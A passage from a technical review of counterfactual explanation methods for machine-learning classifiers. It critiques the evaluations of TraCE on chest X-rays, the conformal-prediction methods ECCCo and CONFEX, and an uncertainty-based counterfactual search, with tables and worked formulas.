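A second comparison tested TraCE on a continuous target, age, which the models predicted from X-rays of healthy people. The searches started from the X-rays of 500 test subjects aged 40 to 70 and aimed for a predicted age of 20. Validity here is the average gap between the predicted age and the target, divided by the target, so lower is better. The third column of the table converts validity to years.

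| Method | Validity (lower is better) | Gap in years | Sparsity (lower) | Proximity (lower) | Realism (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 2.49 | 49.8 | 0.06 | 4.08 | 1.26 |
| Mixup | 0.83 | 16.6 | 0.05 | 3.79 | 1.28 |
| UWCC | 0.74 | 14.8 | 0.09 | 3.81 | 1.33 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.44 | 28.8 | 0.07 | 4.13 | 1.26 |
| Five-model ensemble | 0.45 | 9.0 | 0.05 | 3.89 | 1.32 |
| TraCE | 0.16 | 3.2 | 0.05 | 3.66 | 1.38 |

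TraCE's lead over the ensemble is much larger here than in the diagnosis test. Learn-by-Calibrating had also done well in earlier regression tests.

Plain training's score of 2.49 looks odd. The subjects were 20 to 50 years older than the target, so an accurate age predictor would score between 1.0 and 2.5 if the search left every image unchanged. A score at the very top of that range means the search either failed completely or overshot the target by decades, unless the calculation used some other scale for age. The published objective for this baseline uses cross-entropy, a classification loss, and the paper doesn't say what replaced it for ages. Plain training is therefore a poor reference point in this test, and the ensemble is a better one.

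### Each classifier scored its own counterfactuals

Validity and confidence both come from the classifier that guided the search. The tables therefore compare six methods using six different classifiers, and a method can score well because its classifier's predictions are easy to change.

Suppose a typical healthy X-ray is 1 unit from one classifier's decision boundary and 2 units from another's. If each search moves 1.5 units, the first will usually change the class and the second will not, regardless of which classifier detects pneumonia better. Matching the distances across methods makes the comparison fairer in other ways, but it makes validity depend directly on where each boundary lies.

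Confidence is even easier to inflate. If a two-class model assigns a counterfactual a probability of 0.72 for the target class, doubling the model's logits raises that to 0.87 without changing the image or the predicted class. TraCE's training is designed to prevent such overconfidence, but the paper doesn't report the accuracy or calibration error of any of its classifiers.

Other experiments show that counterfactuals that succeed on one classifier can often fail on another. Hvilshøj and colleagues trained a second classifier to check counterfactuals of face photographs. Van Looveren and Klaise's method succeeded on the first classifier in 81% of attempts, but only 33% of those successes also succeeded on the second. About 27% of all attempts therefore succeeded on both.

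Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, ran a similar check on everyday photographs, such as changing a cheetah into a leopard. AlexNet, an older image classifier, accepted 99% of the counterfactuals made for it, while four other classifiers accepted between 32% and 43% of them. A classifier trained to resist adversarial examples accepted 84% of its own, but the other four accepted between 66% and 76%. Ranking the two classifiers by how often they accepted their own counterfactuals would therefore give the wrong order for anyone who wants counterfactuals that other models also accept.

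A low outside score doesn't necessarily mean the search failed. Väth and colleagues take it as a sign that most of these classifiers rely on features that don't define the class, which a user would want to know. A single outside classifier can also be unreliable. When Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the pixels of a set of MNIST counterfactuals and trained a new outside classifier for them, the agreement rate fell from 73% to 48%. Väth and colleagues therefore recommend using a committee of several classifiers.

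The TraCE comparison would have been more convincing if the same independent classifiers had evaluated all the counterfactuals. The same research group had checked DISC with a newly trained classifier, but the TraCE paper reports no similar check.

The other three measures don't depend on each method's own classifier, and TraCE did well on them too, especially on realism. But an unchanged healthy X-ray would also score well on all three, because it has no changed pixels and looks like real data. The measures therefore support the claim that TraCE's images are plausible, but can't show that the images contain signs of disease.

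### The planted word

Thiagarajan and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They wrote the word PNEUMONIA in the top-left corner of every abnormal image, then trained the autoencoder, classifier and interval estimator on the altered data. The word is a shortcut because it predicts the label perfectly in these images but is unrelated to the patient's lungs.

TraCE exposed the shortcut by changing the top-left corner to make a normal X-ray abnormal, and by removing the word to make an abnormal one normal. The paper's text says TraCE changed the corner "exclusively" in the first case, but a figure caption says "predominantly". The evidence is eight printed examples, with no count of how often the method succeeded.

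This was an easy test because the word appeared on all the abnormal images and none of the normal ones, always in the same place and away from the lungs. It also appeared thousands of times in the autoencoder's training, so the autoencoder could learn to draw it. The encoder might lose a smaller or rarer mark, in which case TraCE could not reveal that a classifier that takes pixels as input relied on it. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) avoids this kind of problem by not using a generative model. It identifies the image evidence that a classifier uses for the target class and transfers it to the original image.

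The test also left out the other five methods. Plain training might have exposed the word just as well, so the result doesn't show that calibration or uncertainty helps find shortcuts.

Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, set a harder test with X-rays from the same collection. They put a black dot with a 9-pixel radius at the centre of about a tenth of the healthy patients' images and most of the sick patients' images (90% according to the text, though the published image counts imply 78%). They then trained one classifier in the ordinary way and another with a method that discourages reliance on the dot by treating images with and without it as separate groups.

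To score the results, they trained a separate detector $d$ to recognise the dot and measured how much its output changed between the original $x$ and the counterfactual $x'$:

$$\text{score}=|d(x)-d(x')|$$

If the detector assigns a 95% probability to a dot being in the original and 5% to one being in the counterfactual, the score is 0.90, which suggests that the classifier relied on the dot. The average score was 0.80 for the ordinary classifier and 0.12 for the other one.

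The two cases differed little on the usual measures. The classifier's prediction changed by an average of 0.91 in one and 0.96 in the other, and the counterfactuals were about equally similar to the originals. The same pattern appeared in a second dataset, CheXpert, where the shortcut was real medical equipment such as pacemakers. The scores there were 0.76 and 0.22, though the detector was less accurate. Kumar and colleagues generated their counterfactuals with a different method, so these figures don't measure TraCE's performance, but the same score would have quantified the result of the planted-word test.

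Their examples weaken another argument in the TraCE paper. When Thiagarajan and colleagues applied TraCE to the unaltered data, the changes were mostly in the chest and made the lungs cloudier. They concluded that the classifier had not learned a shortcut from the scanner or the background. The cloudiness supports this because it is a real sign of pneumonia, but the location is weaker evidence, since a pacemaker or a dot at the centre of the image also lies over the chest.

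### Age-related changes and the diagnosis

TraCE can also test whether one model responds to features that another associates with a patient's age. Thiagarajan and colleagues started with a healthy person's X-ray $x$ and made two counterfactuals. One, $\bar x_A$, aimed for a predicted age of 70, and the other, $\bar x_D$, aimed for an abnormal diagnosis. They then added both sets of changes to the original:

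$$\bar x = x+(\bar x_A-x)+(\bar x_D-x)$$

(The published formulas have both differences the other way round, which would reverse the changes instead of adding them.)

They compared the diagnosis classifier's output for the combined image with its output for $\bar x_D$ alone. Across 500 healthy subjects, adding the age-related changes raised the predicted probability of abnormality by an average of 0.09 ± 0.08. If 0.08 is the standard deviation, the average is clearly above zero, but the effect must have been close to zero for some subjects. They repeated the test with changes that made the X-ray look male instead of female. They saw no apparent effect in four printed examples and gave no average.

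The TraCE paper suggests two readings of this result. If doctors expect older lungs to look more like diseased ones, the result supports the classifier. If age only happens to differ between the two groups in the data, developers should retrain the classifier to ignore it. The paper also warns that the relationship between age and disease need not be causal.

A simpler possible explanation is that the combined image is further from the original than $\bar x_D$ is. Any extra change that makes the lungs look cloudier could raise the probability, even if it has little to do with age. The gender test partly controls for this, but only weakly without an average. A stronger control would add changes that make the person look younger and check whether the probability falls.

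### Independent tests and radiologists' judgements

No independent group appears to have published a test of TraCE on other data by late 2026, so the evidence still comes from the researchers who designed it. Searching for such tests is harder because another method has the same name. *TraCE: Trajectory Counterfactual Explanation Scores* (2023) describes a way to track, for example, whether an intensive-care patient is moving towards survival or death, and does not involve calibrated intervals.

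Researchers have continued to work on the same problem with newer image generators. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) tested their generator on three chest X-ray datasets. They used its counterfactuals to detect a classifier's shortcuts and to make the classifier rely on them less.

The TraCE paper reports no assessment by clinicians, although its images are meant to show signs of disease that a radiologist could check. *Causal Disentanglement for Robust Long-tail Medical Image Generation* (2025) reports one in which ten radiologists examined 100 generated chest X-rays covering five kinds of disease. The intended disease matched their judgement 86% of the time on average, and they also rated how well each image preserved the original patient's anatomy. A similar test would show whether radiologists also see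 abnormalities in the counterfactuals that TraCE's classifier labels "abnormal".

Radiologists can also judge whether a counterfactual looks real. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 generated healthy mammograms and 30 real ones without knowing which were which. The real ones were rated higher, but most ratings in both groups were between 3 and 4.

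In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021), Cohen, Brooks and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals help radiologists, using a method that, like TraCE, changes a chest X-ray's code in an autoencoder. Two radiologists looked at 240 positive predictions, half of them wrong, and rated their confidence in each on a five-point scale. According to a later summary, *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), they saw every prediction twice, once with a counterfactual and once with traditional heatmaps. Counterfactuals raised their confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points (p = 0.01). An ideal explanation would have lowered their confidence in wrong predictions, but it rose by 0.04 points, which was not significant (p = 0.57).

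## 2024 to 2025: requiring a prediction set with only one answer

The 2021 search needs an ensemble, and TraCE needs a classifier that its users train themselves. Conformal prediction can add a measure of uncertainty to almost any classifier that has already been trained. It needs only some labelled examples that were not used in training, and it returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. For a loan application, the set {approve, refuse} means that neither answer has been ruled out, while {approve} means that only approval remains.

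Two methods search for counterfactuals whose prediction set contains only the target class. ECCCo, published in 2024, penalises larger sets, while CONFEX, from October 2025, rejects any counterfactual that has one.

### How conformal prediction builds the set

Paoletti (2025), in *Conformal prediction for reliable AI*, a talk by one of the researchers behind CONFEX, describes the procedure in four steps:

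1. Choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when label $y$ fits the model's prediction for $x$ badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability the model gives to $y$.
2. Compute this score for the true label of each of $n$ calibration examples, which the model did not see in training.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$ and find the cut-off $q$ that a share $1-\alpha$ of the scores do not exceed. The new example's score is unknown, so the calculation assumes the worst and adds one infinite score to the list.
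4. For a new input, put every label with a score of at most $q$ into the prediction set:

$$C(x)=\{\,y : s(x,y)\le q\,\}$$

Suppose nine calibration examples have scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.80, and the acceptable error rate is 20%. Adding the infinite score makes ten scores, and 80% of ten is eight, so the cut-off is the eighth-smallest score, 0.60. A label enters the set if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.40. If the model gives two labels probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, both enter the set. If it gives them 0.90 and 0.10, only the first does.

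The set contains the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$ because the new example's score is equally likely to take any rank among the ten, and eight of those ranks are at or below the cut-off. The guarantee holds for any model and any number of calibration examples, though a poor model will produce large, uninformative sets.

The argument requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Random draws from one population meet this condition.

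### ECCCo: a penalty on larger sets

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, started from a failure of the 2021 search. They ran it on an ordinary MNIST network, without an ensemble or adversarial training, to turn a 9 into a 7. The network was highly confident that the result was a 7, but the image looked like an adversarial example. They designed ECCCo to work with any classifier that has gradients, and without a separate generative model. It minimises

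$$\ell(f,x',y')+\lambda_1\,d(x,x')+\lambda_2\,E(x'\mid y')+\lambda_3\,\Omega(x')$$

The first two terms, the prediction loss and the distance, come from the 2017 method. The third is the counterfactual's energy, defined as minus the logit of the target class. A low energy means that the model treats the input as typical of that class.

Two inputs can have the same confidence but different energies. If the logits are 2 for the target class and −2 for its rival, the target's probability is 0.98. Logits of 8 and 4 give the same probability. But the energies are about −2 and −8, so the energy term favours the second input.

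The energy term comes from joint energy models, which are classifiers that also learn to generate examples. Training one lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of examples the model generates. During a counterfactual search, the weights stay fixed and the generated examples don't depend on the counterfactual $x'$. The energy of $x'$ is therefore the only part of that training loss left to minimise, so the search doesn't need to generate any examples.

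The last term, $\Omega$, penalises large prediction sets. Like Learn-by-Calibrating, ECCCo replaces the hard count with a sigmoid $\sigma$, which here counts each label partially:

$$\Omega(x')=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_y \sigma\Big(\frac{q-s(x',y)}{T}\Big)-\kappa\Big)$$

Here $T$ controls how gradual the count is, and $\kappa=1$ allows one label without penalty. (The paper's appendix prints $s-\alpha$ where the definition of the set requires $q-s$.) With the cut-off of 0.60 from the earlier example and $T=0.1$, probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give a penalty of 0.44, while probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 give 0.04.

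### What the ECCCo experiments found

Altmeyer and colleagues tested ECCCo on eight datasets: three artificial ones, three about credit or housing, and two of images. They measured implausibility as the counterfactual's average distance from real examples of the target class, and unfaithfulness as its average distance from examples generated from the classifier. To generate these examples, they started from random inputs and took 500 noisy steps towards lower energy. The unfaithfulness measure favours ECCCo, which minimises the same energy.

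The table shows results for California Housing, where lower values are better for every measure. REVISE is an earlier method that searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder.

| Classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility | Set-size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 2017 method | 4.04 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| | 2021 search | 4.00 | 1.15 | 0.10 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
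| | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 0.09 |
| | ECCCo without set-size term | 3.70 | 1.94 | 0.10 |
| | ECCCo without energy term | 4.03 | 1.12 | 0.14 |
| Ensemble of joint energy models | 2017 method | 1.71 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| | 2021 search | 1.59 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| | ECCCo without set-size term | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| | ECCCo without energy term | 1.70 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

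With ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals were much further from real houses than those of the 2017 method. With joint energy models they were closer, though not as close as REVISE's. Altmeyer and colleagues consider this the right behaviour, because they think a counterfactual should look realistic only if the model has learned what realistic data look like.

ECCCo also did badly on plausibility for MNIST. Its implausibility was 0.420 with a simple network and 0.387 with a convolutional one, the worst of the five methods both times. The 2017 method scored 0.344 and 0.335. A variant called ECCCo+, which searches a compressed version of the data, did better, scoring 0.306 and 0.310.

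The conformal term made almost no difference. Removing it changed unfaithfulness on California Housing by 0.01, with standard deviations of about 0.08. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about borrowers in financial distress, ECCCo with joint energy models even had a higher set-size penalty than the 2017 method (0.38 against 0.33). Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that minimising uncertainty plays "an important role in achieving faithfulness", but these figures give little support for that. They acknowledge that they used one kind of conformal prediction with a fixed error rate and did not study its role thoroughly.

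### CONFEX: a set of one as a hard constraint

In CONFEX, Bilkhoo and colleagues turned the penalty into a requirement. Their method looks for

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x')=\{y'\}$$

The method solves this by mixed-integer linear programming, an exact technique for problems with linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Many neural networks fit this form. A ReLU, the most common unit, either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged, so a yes-or-no variable can represent which it does. Decision trees also fit, although they have no gradients. If any input meets the constraint, the solver can find the closest one, whereas a gradient search may miss it or fail altogether.

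The softmax function is not linear, so Bilkhoo and colleagues chose a score that avoids it:

$$s(x,y)=\log\frac{\max_{k\ne y}p_k}{p_y}=\max_{k\neq y}l_k-l_y$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $l_k$ its logit. The score is negative when the model favours $y$ and positive when it favours another class.

### With two classes, the constraint is a confidence threshold

Let $L$ be the log-odds of the target class, the logarithm of its probability divided by the other class's. The target's score is then $-L$ and the other class's score is $L$. If the cut-off $q$ is above 0, the other class stays out of the set only when $L>q$, and the target is then certain to be in it. The whole constraint therefore reduces to

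$$L>q,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p(y'\mid x')>\frac{1}{1+e^{-q}}$$

A cut-off of 2.2 requires a confidence above 0.90. The simplest version of CONFEX uses one cut-off for all inputs, so it returns the same counterfactual as an exact search with a confidence threshold.

Conformal prediction gives a principled way to choose the threshold, which Schut and colleagues had simply set at 0.99. It also removes one effect of overconfidence. If a network's logits are all twice as large as they should be, the calibration scores and the cut-off double too, so the same inputs meet the constraint. With a fixed threshold of 0.99, the inflated logits would let the search stop too early.

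Less intuitively, allowing a higher error rate $\alpha$ can require the model to be more confident. If the model makes fewer mistakes than $\alpha$ allows, the cut-off $q$ can come from a correct prediction, which makes it negative. Inputs on which the model is unsure then get an empty set, and a set with only the target requires $L\ge -q$. Raising $\alpha$ lowers $q$ further, which increases the minimum $L$.

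The results for Give Me Some Credit fit this explanation. The network was wrong on about 6.5% of test cases. With one cut-off for all inputs, the average distance to the counterfactual was 0.25 at an error rate of 1%, 0.18 at 2.5%, and 0.04 at both 5% and 7.5%. It rose to 0.09 at 10%, so raising the rate from 7.5% to 10% to make the search easier would have more than doubled the distance.

### Why the guarantee fails for a point found by searching

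The coverage guarantee holds on average over inputs drawn from the same population as the calibration examples. The search chooses a counterfactual because it is close to the original input and the model is confident about it, so the counterfactual is not a random draw from that population.

The guarantee can fail even when the method chooses only among real people. Suppose a model gives 60 of 100 loan applicants the set {approve, refuse}, which always contains the true answer, and gives the other 40 a single answer, which is right for 30 of them. The sets contain the true answer for 90 applicants, as a 10% error rate requires. But a method that selects only applicants with a single answer will choose from a group in which a quarter of the answers are wrong.

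Searching over invented inputs makes the problem worse, because a model can be confident where there are no data. In an artificial two-dimensional example, Bilkhoo and colleagues found that the single cut-off pushed the counterfactual further past the decision boundary but left it in an area without data. Paoletti notes that adversarial attacks also violate exchangeability and cause conformal prediction to lose its coverage.

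Nobody knows the true label of an invented applicant, so the researchers could not measure coverage on the counterfactuals. To approximate it, they matched each test case to the closest other test case whose set contained only the target class. With a single cut-off and a target of 90%, these sets contained the true label only 71% of the time for California Housing and 56% for German Credit, a smaller dataset. These numbers are rough, because the same few test cases may be the closest match for many others.

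A guarantee for searched-for points would have to hold at every possible input, not just on average:

$$P\big(y\in C(x)\mid x=x'\big)\ge 1-\alpha\quad\text{for every }x'$$

With continuous inputs, no method can achieve this from a limited number of examples without assumptions about the data, unless its prediction sets are too large to be informative. The calibration examples almost never include the exact input $x'$. Labels could be distributed differently at $x'$ than at nearby inputs, and no finite sample would reveal the difference. This problem doesn't arise with discrete inputs, because the same input can occur many times.

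### Local cut-offs

Bilkhoo and colleagues therefore settled for an approximation called localised conformal prediction. The cut-off for a candidate counterfactual depends only on calibration examples within a distance $h$ of it, known as the bandwidth. The calculation again adds one infinite score, which has a useful effect when there are few neighbours. At an error rate of 10%, a candidate needs at least nine calibration examples nearby, or its cut-off is infinite and its set contains every label. At 1% it needs 99. The constraint thus keeps the search out of empty regions without any generative model. (The published pseudocode leaves out the infinite score, although the formula in the text includes it.)

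The first version, CONFEX-LCP, builds this calculation into the optimisation problem. Each calibration example adds two yes-or-no variables, one for whether it lies within the bandwidth and one for whether its score is below the cut-off. With a few thousand examples, solving the problem takes a great deal of computation, and Bilkhoo and colleagues did not test this version extensively.

CONFEX-Tree does most of the work in advance:

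1. It separates the calibration examples by category, for instance by type of employment.
2. It splits each group in two along its most spread-out feature, and repeats this until every group spans less than $h$ in every feature.
3. It stores one cut-off and one midpoint for each final group, or leaf.
4. During the search, a candidate takes the cut-off of the leaf it falls in. If any feature differs from the midpoint by more than $h/2$, the cut-off is infinite.

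Looking up a leaf requires far fewer variables than ranking every calibration score. The paper gives no run times for either version, so it isn't clear how much faster CONFEX-Tree is.

Within each leaf, the prediction sets contain the true label at least $1-\alpha$ of the time on average. This is much closer to what a counterfactual needs than an average over the whole population. One remaining gap is that the search minimises distance, so it will tend to stop at the near edge of an acceptable leaf, while the guarantee is an average over the whole leaf.

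Second, the guarantee is an average over random draws of the calibration examples. At a target of 90%, a cut-off based on 999 examples typically gives a true coverage within about one percentage point of the target. With 19 examples, the standard deviation of the true coverage is between six and seven points. Because the search favours leaves where the constraint is easy to meet, it will favour those whose cut-offs are too lenient by chance.

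### Results and the effect of bandwidth

Bilkhoo and colleagues tested CONFEX-Tree on four two-class tabular datasets, using small neural networks and random forests. They measured plausibility with the local outlier factor, which marks an input as +1 if it resembles nearby real examples of the target class and −1 if it is an outlier. The table shows neural-network results at an error rate of 10%.

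| Method | California Housing: distance | Plausibility | German Credit: distance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest valid input | 0.02 | 0.38 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| 2017 method | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 2021 search, single network | 1.71 | −0.98 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| ECCCo | 0.35 | −0.61 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| CONFEX, single cut-off | 0.03 | 0.36 | 1.83 | 0.23 |
| CONFEX-Tree | 0.21 | 0.72 | 2.58 | 1.00 |

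CONFEX-Tree produced the most plausible counterfactuals on both datasets, while using a single cut-off was no better than taking the closest valid input. On German Credit, the gradient methods have shorter average distances than the supposed minimum, partly because the averages leave out applicants for whom those methods failed. The 2017 method succeeded 84% of the time on that dataset.

The comparison favours CONFEX-Tree in several ways. For each dataset, the table shows CONFEX-Tree's results at the bandwidth that gave the most plausible counterfactuals. The 2021 search was tested with one network instead of an ensemble, and ECCCo was apparently tested without the energy-based training that suits it best.

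The paper says the trends on the other two datasets are similar, but the results in its appendix are weaker. On Adult Income, CONFEX-Tree's best plausibility with a neural network was 0.01, compared with 0.23 for the 2017 method and 0.13 for the better of two ECCCo configurations. One possible reason is that the trees for this dataset separated people only by type of employer, so unusual combinations of other categories could still count as local. On Give Me Some Credit, the closest valid input already scored 0.94, which left little room for improvement.

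CONFEX-Tree's counterfactuals were also fairly stable when the original input changed slightly. But the measure divides the change in the counterfactual by its distance from the original input, so distant counterfactuals look more stable. On California Housing, the single-network version of the 2021 search had the best stability by this measure and the worst plausibility.

The bandwidth matters more than any other setting. The next table shows its effect on California Housing with a target coverage of 90%. Bandwidth is a fraction of the median distance between data points, and coverage comes from the simulation with real test cases.

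| Bandwidth | Distance | Plausibility | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 94% |
| 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 84% |
| 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 73% |
| Single cut-off | 0.03 | 0.36 | 71% |

Narrow bandwidths met the target here, and wide ones behaved like a single cut-off. But the search can fail when a narrow bandwidth is combined with a strict error rate. On German Credit with a 1% error rate, the search with a neural network found no counterfactuals at bandwidths up to 0.6. On California Housing with the same error rate and a bandwidth of 0.05, it found only outliers, with a plausibility of −1.00. Bilkhoo and colleagues suggest the method may be settling on unusual calibration examples.

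They conclude that local cut-offs reach the target coverage if the bandwidth is right, but some of their results contradict this. On Adult Income, no bandwidth they tried reached the target at any error rate. On Give Me Some Credit at a 10% error rate, the neural network's coverage was about 86% with a single cut-off, but between 14% and 53% with local ones.

Rare labels may explain the second failure. If 7 in 100 borrowers get into difficulty, a model that gives everyone the set {no difficulty} is right 93% of the time and meets the target. That average is almost no guide to how often sets containing only the rare label are right, and a search towards that label depends entirely on those sets.

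### CONFEX's objections to ECCCo

Bilkhoo and colleagues criticise ECCCo for not addressing the exchangeability problem, not ensuring that the final set contains only one label, and needing energy-based training to produce plausible counterfactuals.

The first two are correct, but ECCCo's objective uses set size as a measure of uncertainty and does not guarantee coverage for the counterfactual. The second has practical consequences, since ECCCo failed to reach the target class for 16% to 21% of German Credit applicants in the CONFEX tests. CONFEX avoids such failures by solving the problem exactly, which limits it to fairly small models. Its networks had 50 hidden units, and Bilkhoo and colleagues accept that gradient methods like ECCCo will scale better.

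The third criticism is partly a disagreement about aims. ECCCo also runs on ordinary networks, and Altmeyer and colleagues would treat an implausible result as information about the network. That information is little help to someone who wants realistic advice about a loan.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Even if the local guarantee held perfectly, it would mean only that the model's sets usually contain the true outcome among people who already resemble the counterfactual. It would not cover an applicant who changes to match the counterfactual, because people who have always earned £45,000 may repay their loans for reasons that don't apply to someone who has just had a sudden pay rise.

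*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) uses "counterfactual" in its causal sense. It makes the related point that coverage of a prediction doesn't translate simply into a guarantee about actions based on it, because the outcome may depend on the action. Its method builds a separate prediction set for each possible action.

Two other papers combine conformal prediction and counterfactuals for different purposes. *Counterfactual Explanations for Conformal Prediction Sets* (Maalej, Sönströd and Johansson, 2025) looks for the smallest change that alters a prediction set, to explain the set itself. *Individualised Counterfactual Examples Using Conformal Prediction Intervals* (Adams, Reinert and colleagues, 2025) chooses counterfactuals for a particular recipient. According to Bilkhoo and colleagues, this second method represents what the person already knows as a second classifier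 and uses conformal prediction to find an informative example, but does not keep a formal guarantee.

*From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) is a more direct successor. It applies the constraint to insurance pricing, where the model predicts a number, and requires the whole conformal interval to stay within an upper limit on the outcome. If the limit is £1,000 in claims and the interval extends £300 either side of the prediction, the prediction must fall to £700. When all intervals have the same width, the constraint only sets a stricter target for the prediction, as a single cut-off does for two classes.

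The paper acknowledges that its error bound applies to the profiles the constraint accepts, not to the specific counterfactual the search returns. It therefore uses locally adaptive conformal prediction, which widens the interval for inputs where the model tends to make larger errors. This makes the constraint harder to meet for those inputs, but the coverage guarantee is still an average over policyholders drawn from the calibration population.

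## 2025 to 2026: treating the two uncertainties separately

A conformal prediction set may contain two labels because the classes overlap (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has seen too little data (epistemic uncertainty), and the set looks the same in both cases. A low target probability is ambiguous in the same way. Sokol and colleagues argue that a counterfactual search should treat the two uncertainties as separate problems. They also propose that most of the qualities researchers want in a counterfactual can be expressed as limits on one or the other. If so, a model with trustworthy uncertainty estimates would need only a simple explainer, without a generative model or a purpose-built measure of realism.

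### Qualities as limits on uncertainty

This framework searches for the input $x'$ with the highest target probability among those that satisfy a limit on uncertainty. The entropy decomposition gives the epistemic, aleatoric and total uncertainty, written $E$, $A$ and $T$. Some limits apply to the uncertainty at the candidate itself, and others to the average uncertainty over random points $u$ in a small ball around it.

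| Quality | Limit | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | $E(x')\approx 0$ | The candidate lies where the model had data |
| Connectedness | $\mathbb{E}_u[E(u)]\approx 0$ | Its surroundings do too |
| Discriminativeness | $A(x')\approx 0$ | It could not pass for another class |
| Robustness | $\mathbb{E}_u[T(u)]\approx 0$ | It keeps the target class after small changes to the model or the input |

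A candidate at the edge of the data can be plausible without being well connected. Suppose two candidates each have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.02, so both count as plausible. Three sampled neighbours of the first have uncertainties of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02, which average 0.02. Those of the second have 0.02, 0.30 and 0.40, which average 0.24, so only the first candidate is well connected.

Robustness is based on total uncertainty because new data can move the decision boundary both where examples are few and where classes overlap. Averaging over a neighbourhood also helps people who follow the advice imprecisely, such as an applicant who aims for an income of £45,000 but reaches £44,000.

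Closeness and sparsity don't fit this scheme, because uncertainty at a point doesn't depend on where the search started. Sokol and colleagues still tried to capture closeness. A close counterfactual usually lies just past the decision boundary, where total uncertainty is near its two-class maximum of 1 bit, so they searched for a high target probability with $T(x')\approx 1$. These two aims conflict, and a point on the boundary can still be far from the original. On a dataset about bank customers, the average distance was 398, compared with 23 when the search only maximised the target probability.

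The scheme also does not account for whether a person could carry out the change. A model cannot usually learn from a table of data that age only rises, so someone has to supply that information.

### Why a high target probability may not be enough

Schut and colleagues argued that separate terms are unnecessary because raising the target probability reduces both uncertainties. Sokol and colleagues agree that it reduces both, but object that the probability alone does not show which uncertainty remains. An average target probability of 0.9 could come from ten models that all give 0.9, which leaves only aleatoric uncertainty, or from nine that give 1 and one that gives 0, which leaves only epistemic uncertainty.

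With more than two classes, the way the remaining probability is split among the other classes also matters. Sokol and colleagues offer a second version of discriminativeness that makes the runner-up class as unlikely as possible. The two versions can rank candidates differently. If the models agree on probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for one candidate and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for another, the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.97 bits for the first and 1.37 bits for the second. The first candidate therefore does better under the limit on aleatoric uncertainty, although its runner-up class is more likely.

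These distinctions matter less at the 2021 threshold of 0.99, because a point that meets it can have little uncertainty of either kind. But the threshold applies only to the point itself, so the argument for checking the neighbourhood still holds.

The experiments give the separate epistemic limit modest support. Sokol and colleagues report that it improved plausibility, measured as the distance to the nearest real example, across nine datasets combined. Individually, limiting epistemic uncertainty at the candidate itself beat maximising the target probability on only three of the nine. On two of those three, the average target probability also fell, from 0.97 to 0.64 for diabetes and from almost 1 to 0.56 for Titanic passengers. The neighbourhood version did better on six datasets, but by more than 5% only on the Titanic data.

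### A search in two stages

The full method combines these limits in one objective. It works as follows:

1. The search starts at the original input.
2. It samples points from a ball of fixed radius around the current candidate.
3. It adds up their epistemic uncertainties to get $E_B$ and their aleatoric uncertainties to get $A_B$.
4. It computes the gradient of the objective and moves the candidate in the direction that raises it.
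5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the target probability reaches a chosen level or the search runs out of steps.

The objective changes once the target probability $p$ reaches 0.5:

$$\ell=\begin{cases}\log p-\lambda_1 e^{E_B} & \text{if } p<0.5\\[2pt] \log p-\lambda_1 e^{E_B}-\lambda_2 e^{A_B} & \text{if } p\ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

The search penalises epistemic uncertainty from the start, which should keep the whole route near real data. It can't avoid aleatoric uncertainty at first, because the route from one class to another often crosses a region where the two overlap. Once the target class is the most probable, the aleatoric term pushes the candidate out of that region.

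The exponentials keep the $\log p$ term from dominating the uncertainty terms. When the target probability is 0.01, the gradient of $\log p$ contains a factor of 100. The gradient of $e^{E_B}$ contains the factor $e^{E_B}$, which is 2.7 if 20 sampled points each have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.05, and 148 if they each have 0.25. The search can therefore move freely through regions of low epistemic uncertainty but is pushed strongly away from regions where it is high.

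Sokol and colleagues tested two versions. The uncertainty-only version adds a reward, $\lambda_2 e^{A_{\max}}$, for the highest aleatoric uncertainty in the ball. This is an indirect substitute for closeness, since it favours candidates that still have an overlap region nearby. The other version drops that reward and, once $p$ reaches 0.5, subtracts

$$\lambda_2\big(\lVert x-x'\rVert_1+\lVert x-x'\rVert_2\big)$$

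Distance and aleatoric uncertainty share the weight $\lambda_2$, so a user cannot ask for more closeness without also changing the pressure against ambiguity.

### Results on nine tabular datasets

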